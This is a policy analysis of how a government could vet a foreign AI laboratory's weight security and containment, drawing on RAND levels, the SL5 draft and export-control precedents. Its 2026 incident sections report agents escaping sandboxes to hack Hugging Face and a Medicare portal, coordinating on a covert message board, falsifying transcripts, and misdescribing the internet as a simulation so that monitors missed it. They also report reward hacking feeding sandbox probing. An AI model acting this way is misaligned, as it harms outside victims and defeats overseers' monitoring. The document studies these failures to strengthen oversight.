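### From a scale to a standard

RAND offered its lists for calibration and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An inspector needs something more exact, and the SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to write it for the top security level. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a draft technical standard and a roadmap among the group's main planned outputs.

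In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues describe the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and the access a state has built up over decades. They expect SL5 to matter most for a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research, which is also one of A's possible triggers. Their first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and they wrote it as additions to a catalogue of controls from NIST, the US standards agency.

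In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside a larger network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single building and may run only tested, cryptographically signed code. AI systems that carry out research experiments work in confined machines in the larger network. Developers have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to spread a training run over several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

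For A, the weak point of the draft is that the laboratory's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the facility. That may be enough for a company protecting its own property, but A would want someone else to decide.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the method from model weights to research know-how, with 44 attack routes and five security levels of its own. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. B therefore has a fair reason to restrict where A's inspectors go.

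*AI Integrity* (2026) deals with tampering and proposes that NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, develop voluntary security standards for frontier developers. These would cover tracking where training data came from, fingerprinting model versions and checking that nobody has altered the weights. A saboteur can give a model a hidden loyalty without stealing anything, so a laboratory could meet a standard for protection against theft and still miss this kind of tampering. The proposal dates from June 2026, which suggests that the US government still had no official standard of this kind to give a foreign laboratory.

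A written standard would not be enough either. RAND has also studied how governments get nuclear, chemical and health-care organisations to follow security rules, and concludes that a working regime needs capable institutions, verification and enforcement as well as requirements. A government can create all of these by law at home, but A has to bargain for them abroad.

### What to ask of a foreign site

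A laboratory can easily claim to have most of the measures in these documents in place. For each of these measures, A should ask for evidence that B would find hard to fake.

It makes sense to check the copies of the weights first. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy. B can draw up a register of copies in an afternoon, so an inspector would have to verify it by choosing some servers, backup drives and laptops, watching B's staff search them for large unexplained files, and comparing the register with logs that employees can't edit. Laptops are worth including because, in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the head of the SL5 Task Force says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines.

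The standard can also limit how many people have access to the weights. RAND suggests that at SL3 no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits output, no more than 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to copy them. Some of its experts wanted to cut access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this was unnecessary. Whatever the limit, A can test whether it holds. The inspector could watch B's staff produce the list of permissions from the live system, then ask someone on the list to try copying a dummy file without a second person's approval. The file would be stored under the same rules as the weights.

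The software needs the same attention. Even a program that returns a single weight on request lets somebody collect them all by running it repeatedly. RAND adds that popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work give full access to the weights.

Staff screening is harder for B to demonstrate. Thiergart and colleagues would have everyone complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the two most sensitive of their five tiers, the laboratory would also interview the employee and their references. It would repeat the screening every 13 to 18 months, depending on the tier. RAND is stricter and calls for extensive screening every six months for people with access, from SL3 upwards. But B can hardly let A read the files, because details of employees' debts and foreign relatives would help A recruit spies. A could settle for anonymised figures on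 how many people the laboratory screened, refused and later removed. It could also ask what happened when employees reported a colleague. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases.

An attacker who alters a chip in the factory can get around every later defence. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to confirm that each chip blocks the host computer from accessing its memory and rejects unsigned software. An inspector should choose the sample from the racks. Chips can also provide evidence remotely through attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement identifying itself and the software it started with.

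Attestation would be convenient for A, but A would have to trust the chip's maker. A has little reason to trust a signature from B's own chips, and if B uses A's chips instead, B will wonder what else A built into them. Current products also fall short of the draft standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor to isolate their memory, and manufacturers don't design the protections in commercial chips to withstand physical attack.

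Physical protection is easier for an outsider to judge because much of it is visible. At SL3, anyone walking from a public area to the machines should have to pass through at least two locked or guarded entrances, and guards should sweep the premises for intruders about every hour. The SL5 draft adds windowless enclosures, double-door entrances that control admission, a ban on wireless devices, and metal racks that block radio signals. Inspectors can walk the route, set off an alarm and time the response, and measure signals outside the walls. B can't add most of this quickly, so A should review B's building plans before construction starts.

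The remaining item is an independent attack test, which comes closest to checking whether the other protections work. RAND's version for SL3 gives an elite outside team a large budget, the system's design and code, and an employee's login. The team tests each layer of defence separately, and a failure in any layer counts as a failure of the whole system. At SL4, testers also try to get the weights out. A should ask for the full list of what the team broke, because a report with no findings more likely means that the team was weak than that the laboratory has no flaws. A should also ask for proof that the attacks that succeeded in the first test failed in a second one.

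Choosing the testers will be awkward because B won't invite A's best hackers into its network, and A won't trust a team that answers to B. Specialists from a third country acceptable to both might be good enough to test for SL3. To test for SL5, they would have to imitate the best state services, which few people outside those services can do. Passing a test also shows only that one team couldn't get in during the time it had.

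### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The limit on outgoing data is the only item on the list whose benefit A can calculate. The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit per second (10^9 bits per second) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

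But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND points out that models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, so a model stored at 16 bits per weight can be shrunk to a quarter of its size. Many models are also made of partly separate components, and some of those components might be dangerous without the rest. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file.

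| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Reduced copy (100 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

In the first two rows, the limit gives somebody time to notice the theft. Nine days help little if nobody watches the traffic, and 22 hours may be too short over a weekend. The last row uses an example from RAND's SL3 measures, a server that accepts any amount of code and data but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. In that row, the limit protects the weights even if nobody detects the attempt, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it.

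A also has to check whether B limits output per account or across all accounts, because only a total limit protects against a group of conspirators or an attacker who has taken over many accounts. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive a gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would then need more than eight years to take out the reduced copy, but somebody who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. RAND's other suggestion, a total of less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, would limit all accounts together to less than 10 gigabytes a year from this model.

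To verify the limit, an inspector would find every cable that leaves the protected area, confirm that each passes through the limiting device, and have B send a large meaningless file at full speed. The transfer should slow to the agreed rate and set off an alarm. Thiergart and colleagues already require regular exfiltration tests (attempts to smuggle data out), so B would be familiar with this kind of test and would only need to repeat it with an inspector watching.

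The method works only if the weights are much larger than the data the laboratory has to send out, and Thiergart and colleagues say that developers need other controls if this isn't so. A public service can make this condition hard to meet. A million users each receiving 100 bytes of text per second would together receive 100 megabytes per second, enough to carry a terabyte in less than three hours. The limit is therefore better suited to a laboratory that uses its best model internally than to one that sells access to it. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

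The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, stealing a second copy from a building without the device, or distilling the model through the public service. Research know-how takes up so little space that no practical limit would stop its theft. If developers learn to fit dangerous abilities into much smaller models, the times in the table will shrink in proportion.

### What developers have shown so far

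A government would find very little public information about a foreign laboratory's security level. The head of the SL5 Task Force says in her talk that developers' positions on the scale are not publicly stated anywhere, and she offers only her own estimate. Hendrycks and Khoja describe frontier laboratories as remarkably lax, but this is also a judgement from outside.

Anthropic has named the attackers it wants to stop. Its report on the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025 describes security measures against attackers other than states, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, and control over the software on employees' devices. Their aim is roughly that of SL3, although the two scales have separate requirements. Anthropic also wrote that it expected "over time" to lower its data limits enough to make undetected theft very difficult, so it had evidently not done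 so yet. All of this is the company's own account, which A would need an outsider to confirm.

Other evidence gives only rough bounds. RAND thinks most frontier developers might already be taking the lower-level measures for protecting know-how, since these match ordinary good practice. At the upper end, the SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. This suggests that no American laboratory had reached SL5 when the task force wrote its draft, since senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it and would presumably have known.

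There is even less basis for a comparison with Chinese laboratories, partly because RAND's scale refers to American rules. It uses NIST requirements for government contractors at SL3, the US government's strictest cloud-security baseline at SL4, and protection equivalent to that for top-secret material at SL5. A Chinese laboratory has no obvious reason to measure itself against these, and Washington might not accept the result if it did. The two governments would first have to agree on Chinese equivalents. They could reach an agreement without sharing model parameters or core technology, so it should meet Liu Chong's condition for shared terms.

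### When the host government has access

So far the thief has been someone both A and B want to keep out, but B's own government could also take the weights. RAND assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights secretly, and warns that a laboratory will find them much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating at home. The government can send police to the laboratory, threaten an employee's family, or ask the management for access. One of RAND's 38 routes is access that the organisation's own leaders approve. Its example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet traffic under court authorisation.

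Better security can make this worse for A. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private screening is good enough for SL5 and suggest that laboratories may need classified contracts or new legal powers to get the state's help. If A insists on SL5, it may push B's laboratory and intelligence service closer together.

No theft standard can stop B's government from using a model built in B, and A's fear of that is a separate problem. But A can reasonably ask that the standard cover the government's copies too. If the laboratory keeps two carefully guarded copies and a ministry keeps a third on an ordinary server, a criminal will steal the ministry's copy. B could declare how many copies its agencies hold and apply the same standard to them, but I doubt that many intelligence services, including those of the United States, would agree.

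If B is a customer and the weights belong to one of A's companies, the weights have to be protected from B's own government, which has physical control of the building. The main protection would be encryption and tamper-resistant chips, but commercial chips don't yet offer enough security against someone who has time to take a machine apart. Until they do, A's company would be safer keeping its most capable models out of such a site.

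### When the developer publishes the weights

All of this assumes that B wants to keep the weights secret. RAND notes that securing particular copies has no value once a laboratory has published the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. A could spend a year checking a laboratory's locks and permissions, and the laboratory could make the result worthless within minutes by publishing the weights.

If B's laboratory publishes its model, the effect for A is the same as if everyone had stolen it, although publication isn't a security failure and many developers see it as a benefit to researchers and to countries that can't train their own models. Before asking about anything else, A should therefore ask whether the laboratory intends to publish the model, who decides, and what tests come first. The agreement would then have to include a promise not to publish models above some level of capability.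 B's government may find that promise hard to make if its companies rely on open models to win users abroad.

The standard still matters for models that a developer holds back. A developer may publish one model and keep a stronger one for its own research, and A probably asked for vetting because of the stronger one. But A can't assume that the gap between the two models will stay wide, and each release gives other developers a better starting point for catching up.

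## Setting the standard for containment and safe development

Containment can fail even if the weights never leave the building. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, models got into the systems of three outside organisations without copying themselves anywhere.

Containment depends on the whole installation, including the machines, the software services they share, the contractors who run some of the tests, and the people who respond to alarms. A model may therefore be safe to run in one installation but not in another. In July, OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no direct connection to the internet. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents found that service's route to the outside. An inspector who examined only the sandboxes would probably have approved them.

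### What failed in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in started as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' escape to previously unknown flaws in the package service, which agents had also used as an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

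OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

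Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the company's cases to a simpler cause. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access in test environments at Irregular, a contractor, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one case, models reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

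Anthropic found these cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 old test runs. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted that Anthropic's answers gave no indication that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The search also missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

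In the Medicare case, OpenAI had deliberately given the agent internet access to research public spending on medicine. When an Australian government statistics portal refused it some information, the agent found a way in. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but, according to OpenAI, no patient records, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August and on 10 September emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later.

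| Incident | Type of cause | Scale | Time to detection | Time from detection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Unknown software flaws, and alarms that didn't stop the run | About 700 agents in the attack | 9 days after the breach began | Victim the same day, public the next day |
| Anthropic's first three cases, from April | A contractor's environment left open to the internet | Six runs, three organisations | About three months for the earliest | Victims after 3 days, public after 6 |
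| Medicare portal, June | An agent with permitted internet access went beyond its task | One portal, non-public statistics | About eight weeks | Operator after 29 days, public about two weeks later |

Another incident occurred on 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its list of repairs. An agent in a training run got past a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and had made the incident public by 25 September.

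Government testers have had failures too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet. The institute reported in August that the model had taken unauthorised actions there during the test. OpenAI lists an incident with its own models at the same institute. If A offers to send a test team, B can fairly ask how that team contains the models it tests.

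### A containment checklist

These failures suggest what A should examine and how it could check B's answers.

| Item | What B should show | A check that is hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | The test environment has no route out, including through shared services | Harmless connection attempts from inside, before each series of tests |
| Credentials | Each job has its own short-lived passwords, which open nothing else | Staff try an expired password, and use a current one on systems it shouldn't open |
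| Permitted tools | Each tool has a written purpose and limits | Compare the approved list with what a randomly chosen job can reach |
| Test and live systems | An intruder on a test machine can't reach company secrets, customers or weights | Testers start on a test machine and try to get further |
| Logging | Records sit where agents can't alter them | Staff create known events and look for them in the records |
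| Alarm and shutdown | Someone on duty can stop any run | An unannounced alarm at night, with a stopwatch |
| Outside contractors | The same rules apply at their sites | The same connection attempts there |
| Drills | The laboratory rehearses escapes and repairs what fails | Repeat a drill that went badly |

Separating test systems from live ones also protects against theft. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI evaluation reached the company's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent with that much access might eventually reach the model weights. A laboratory whose containment and security teams work separately could easily overlook the connection between containment and theft.

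The accounts of the Hugging Face case don't quite match on logging. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Whichever account is right, A can require a second record, made by network equipment outside the agents' reach, and compare it with the logs.

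A model's written reasoning can cause automatic monitors to miss dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the live ones that block dangerous actions caught the behaviour reliably. But the monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because they relied on the model's account, which described the real internet as a simulation. An inspector should therefore ask what a monitor bases its judgement on. For example, a rule that stops any unexpected outside connection doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

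### Documents, records and live tests

A review of Anthropic's documents would probably have missed the main weakness, which was that the test environment was open to the internet. Neither company knew this, so the documents would presumably have described the environment as sealed. A single attempt to load a public web page from the test machine would have exposed the mistake. A reader could have noticed, however, that the models' instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

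Documents would have been more useful at OpenAI. A careful reviewer could have objected to the design giving many jobs the same password for the package service, or to it letting untrusted agents share a service that had a route outside. No document could have revealed flaws that nobody knew about. An attack test might have found them, although a test team can miss a flaw that a thousand agents working for days will find.

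OpenAI's operating records were the most revealing evidence, and neither policies nor a technical test would have replaced them. They showed that the alarm of 27 June worked, but the staff who answered it let the run continue. A should ask for a record of every containment alarm from the past year, including who answered it, what they decided and how long it took. B may have good reasons to black out technical details, but the times and decisions reveal little sensitive information.

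A test for leaks would not have helped with the Medicare portal, because OpenAI intended the agent to use the internet. A reviewer could have asked who was watching the agent and what limits it had. To test how the agent behaves when a website refuses its request, B would have to build a decoy site that withholds some data, tell the agent to respect refusals, and see whether it stops.

The September incident suggests that a good test result won't stay valid for long. OpenAI warns that security gaps appear when engineers make several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A should require a new test after any significant change to the network and whenever B starts running a more capable model.

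Anthropic now sets out a procedure that A could adopt almost unchanged. Before an evaluation, the model under test examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The testers also confirm that every task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task has more reason to look for another way to pass. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

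A's inspector could watch the model try to escape and learn only whether it succeeded. To guard against a weak test, B's staff could leave one harmless weakness in place and confirm that the model finds it. Even so, a model's failure to escape today is weak evidence about whether next year's model could.

### Testing before and during training

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a standard that applied only at release would not have covered it. B's capability tests therefore have to begin before training, with a forecast of what the new model will be able to do. They also have to continue at fixed points during training, with a limit at each point on what the model may reach.

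Tests during training can also catch bad habits as they form. Developers train agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. If a model completes a task by cheating, the reward makes cheating more likely. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its prototype, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more as training went on, and that nobody had acted on this at the time.

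Anthropic tested the link directly by training a model on 80 of its real training environments, all of which let a model earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models. Although these were only simulations, they give A a reason to ask about the quality of B's training tasks as well as the strength of its containment. When Anthropic reviewed its own environments in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use. It also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A could ask how often B's reviewers do this, and whether anyone checks their work.

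Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than good isolation. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The lower rate is an improvement, but it is still too high for the operator of a dangerous installation to rely on the models' behaviour.

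Demanding more tests also poses a difficulty for A. To measure what a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and give it a reason to attack something. The laboratory's containment risk is greatest during these tests, as most of the 2026 cases illustrate. So A should settle the containment standard before it demands the tests.

### Authority to stop

Under rules OpenAI published in August, severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people who answer are allowed to end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. But in August OpenAI was still building a way to end a run automatically when nobody answers, and still clarifying who has authority over which decisions. A could check progress on both with one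 unannounced drill.

Stopping a whole programme is harder than stopping a test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to a model's abilities, once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The version in force since February 2026 drops that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under a similar condition, B's laboratory might keep going because A's laboratories are close behind, so A, as the vetting state, would have to offer some restraint of its own before it could count on B's.

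The record of actual stops is more encouraging than the policies. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning later in the summer. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, and in February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating. That loss was small, but Anthropic accepted it months before any public scandal, whereas OpenAI stopped under pressure from a crisis. For A, a modest stop that no outsider had requested is probably the better evidence, provided B can prove it from dated records.

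### Reporting incidents

OpenAI attributed its silence over Medicare to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned to notify people even when it has only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

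OpenAI did better after it added alarms to its training runs. It told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A could reasonably set 48 hours as the limit for a first notice, followed by a fuller report. It should also agree in advance on which office receives the notice, since the Australian email lay unread for a day and a half. The incident channel between the United States and China could serve this purpose.

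The fuller report should come from someone other than the developer. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models. After a longer analysis, it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models had believed. Anthropic was honest both times, but its first account was still misleading. METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether the planned fixes address the root cause. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

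### Which duties anyone can enforce

Most of these measures are company policy, which a company can change. An internal group oversees OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks, and makes recommendations to the leadership. A board committee sits above the group. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A can read such reports, but they give it no rights.

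American law adds a few requirements. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on computing to review past runs for misbehaviour. The law defines critical incidents narrowly, mainly as those involving death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so the Hugging Face break-in might not count.

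China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is closer to the subject of this kind of vetting because it lists escape from test environments as a danger. It also gives Chinese developers a common text, while each American company writes its own. But the framework is guidance, so A couldn't treat its provisions as binding on a Chinese laboratory. It is more useful as shared vocabulary, since an American request about such escapes would refer to a danger already described in China's own framework.

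China's binding rules mostly concern services for the public. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, but exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public. An internal prototype like the one at OpenAI would fall outside them. Since November 2025, separate rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours, a far shorter deadline than California's. The authorities can punish operators who hide an incident. These rules would clearly apply if agents damaged the laboratory's own network, but it is less clear that a laboratory would have to report its agent's attack on somebody abroad.

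In both countries, then, the duties that a government can enforce largely do not cover internal testing, where the 2026 failures happened. State A can't enforce B's domestic law, but it can ask B to extend an existing duty, such as China's four-hour rule, to escapes from test environments, and to share proof of compliance. A victim's own government can also act after the damage is done. Australia is examining whether the Medicare breach was a crime, and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

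### How governments judge foreign biological laboratories

The nearest precedent for vetting containment abroad comes from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Their containment also depends on the whole installation, including airflow, doors, waste treatment, and staff who follow procedures even when tired. The standard American handbook, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, calls for checks on a high-containment laboratory before it opens, every year afterwards, and after any significant modification. AI laboratories change their systems far more often, so annual checks would be much too infrequent.

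Funders have turned such standards into conditions for foreign laboratories. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires foreign institutions seeking its funding for work on the most dangerous pathogens to show safeguards equivalent to American ones, including security, training and control over who handles the material. Equivalence is a helpful idea for AI because B could keep its own rules if it showed that they achieve the same result as A's.

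An executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025 applies a blunter test. It directs agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful or more transmissible, in countries of concern such as China. It also covers other countries whose oversight is too weak to ensure compliance with American standards. Because the test is applied to the country's oversight, a careful laboratory in a badly supervised country loses its funding too. This is cheaper than inspecting every laboratory, and it gives governments a reason to improve their supervision. But it gives individual laboratories little reason to improve, and it affects only American funding. A state that funds none of B's AI research has no funding to withdraw, although it may control chips or a market that B wants.

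The Wuhan Institute of Virology shows that a visit can reveal safety problems at an accredited laboratory, and that cutting off funding may not get a funder the records it wants. In a cable of January 2018, American diplomats who had visited the institute reported a serious shortage of trained staff to run its new maximum-containment laboratory safely, which they had learned about from scientists there. China had already accredited the laboratory. Years later, the NIH asked for laboratory notebooks from work it had helped to fund, and the institute didn't provide them. In September 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, but it still didn't have the notebooks. A vetting agreement for AI should therefore secure access to the records before B receives whatever A is offering in return.

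## Attaching conditions to chip exports and market access

If B needs something that A controls, A can provide it on the condition that B meets A's standards for security and containment. A then needs no treaty or general right to inspect, because B accepts the checks in order to get what it needs. B usually needs chips, which A controls through export licences, but it can also need permission to sell an AI model in A's market.

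An export licence with conditions usually follows the same steps. The buyer applies and describes its site, and A's officials assess it and attach conditions. After delivery, the buyer sends reports and the officials visit. If the buyer breaks the conditions, A revokes the licence. The United States has used this process for decades, and some of its most instructive experience comes from its earliest computer exports.

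### Supercomputers under guard

A computer that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion. In the 1980s and 1990s, many foreign buyers of American supercomputers therefore had to agree to a safeguard plan. The buyer promised to run only approved work, guard the machine, log who used it and for what, and let American officials inspect the machine and the logs. Under the strictest plans, the seller's staff also worked on site.

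An engineer who is on site every day may notice a missile laboratory booking time on the machine at night, whereas an annual inspector will probably just find it forecasting the weather. At an AI data centre, someone from the supplier could fill the same role if they could see the job schedule and the containment alarms. B would find that harder to accept than a visit, and one engineer could follow only a small part of what thousands of chips are doing.

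India's experience shows a drawback of such conditions. In the mid-1980s it asked for a powerful Cray supercomputer. The United States, worried about nuclear and missile work, eventually approved a smaller one for weather forecasting, under safeguards. India set up its own supercomputer centre in 1988, which by 1991 had built the PARAM 8000 from many ordinary processors working together. The conditions may have kept the Cray on weather forecasting, but they also gave India a reason to build a supercomputer it could use without US restrictions.

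The safeguards were also limited by the rule that decided who needed a licence. By the mid-1990s, American companies could sell many fast computers to civilian buyers in Russia without one, so the seller had to judge whether a buyer was really civilian. In 1996, machines from Silicon Graphics and IBM reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. The US government learned of the purchases when Russia's atomic energy minister announced them. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million. Congress meanwhile ordered officials to check every computer above a set speed after delivery to countries such as Russia and China.

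### What an end-use check can find

In an end-use check, an official of the exporting state visits the buyer to confirm that an item is where the licence says and that the buyer uses it as agreed. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles these checks for goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS completed more than 1,500 checks in the 2023 fiscal year, a record at the time, with only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad and some help from agents sent from the United States. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

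In 2004 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that such visits provide "limited assurance". Over three years, the Commerce Department had checked 428 of the 7,680 licences it approved for countries of concern, or about 6 per cent. The quality of the checks was a bigger problem than their number. Officials frequently didn't check whether buyers were keeping to the licence conditions and often lacked the technical training to do so, and some buyers didn't know what the conditions were.

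This matters more for AI than it did for machine tools. An officer with a list of serial numbers can confirm that a rack of chips is at the right address. But A would have to send specialists to each site for days to find out whether an employee could copy the model weights or whether a test environment has a route to the internet.

Under an April 2004 understanding between the US and China, American officials who want to check a company in China must send a request to the Chinese commerce ministry, which arranges the visit and accompanies them. Beijing could therefore prevent a check just by delaying it. In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy of putting a company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder, if the host government delayed a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List, which blocks most exports to it. By December, enough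 checks had taken place for BIS to remove about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List.

A fixed deadline with a known penalty is worth copying, but giving weeks of notice works much better for some checks than for others. B can't easily replace several thousand missing chips in two months, but it can correct a list of permissions in an afternoon and loosen it again after the visit.

Weapons exports show that checks can fall behind even when the recipient is friendly. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that inventories were overdue for just over $1 billion of the roughly $1.7 billion in sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine that required extra monitoring. This didn't mean that anybody had diverted the weapons. Ukraine was at war, and people had more urgent work to do. A state that relies on an ally to report on its own AI laboratories should expect some late checks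 too.

### Approving a data centre in advance

BIS applied this experience to AI in October 2024 by creating the Data Center Validated End-User programme. An approved operator abroad could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, in exchange for more scrutiny than an ordinary buyer faces. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out the whole procedure.

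The operator had to list its current and potential customers, disclose any dealings with organisations under US sanctions, and describe the physical and digital security of each location. It also had to submit plans for cybersecurity, logging, staff screening and incidents, and explain how much compute each type of use would need. The host government had to give the US government assurances about safe and secure use. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then judged the application, and could require a visit before approving it.

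After approval, the operator had to report every six months on its stock of chips, how they were being used and for which customers. It also had to report any important change promptly and admit American officials for on-site reviews. It could move chips only to another of its own approved locations, unless BIS agreed otherwise. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the approval.

This is a good procedure for A to copy. The host government's assurances are especially useful, because a data centre operator can't promise that the host country's police won't interfere with the machines. But the programme set no minimum level of security. BIS would write conditions for each operator according to the risk, so two approved sites could have very different levels of protection.

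The conditions also bound the operator only while the chips required a licence for that destination. A future government that relaxed export rules to help its chip makers would also end the vetting, perhaps unintentionally. A could avoid this by putting the security conditions in a separate contract or an agreement with B's government.

If the operator is only a landlord, it controls the doors and the network, but a laboratory renting space there decides what passwords its agents get and who answers an alarm at night. A would have to make the operator pass the containment conditions on to its tenants, with a right to check compliance.

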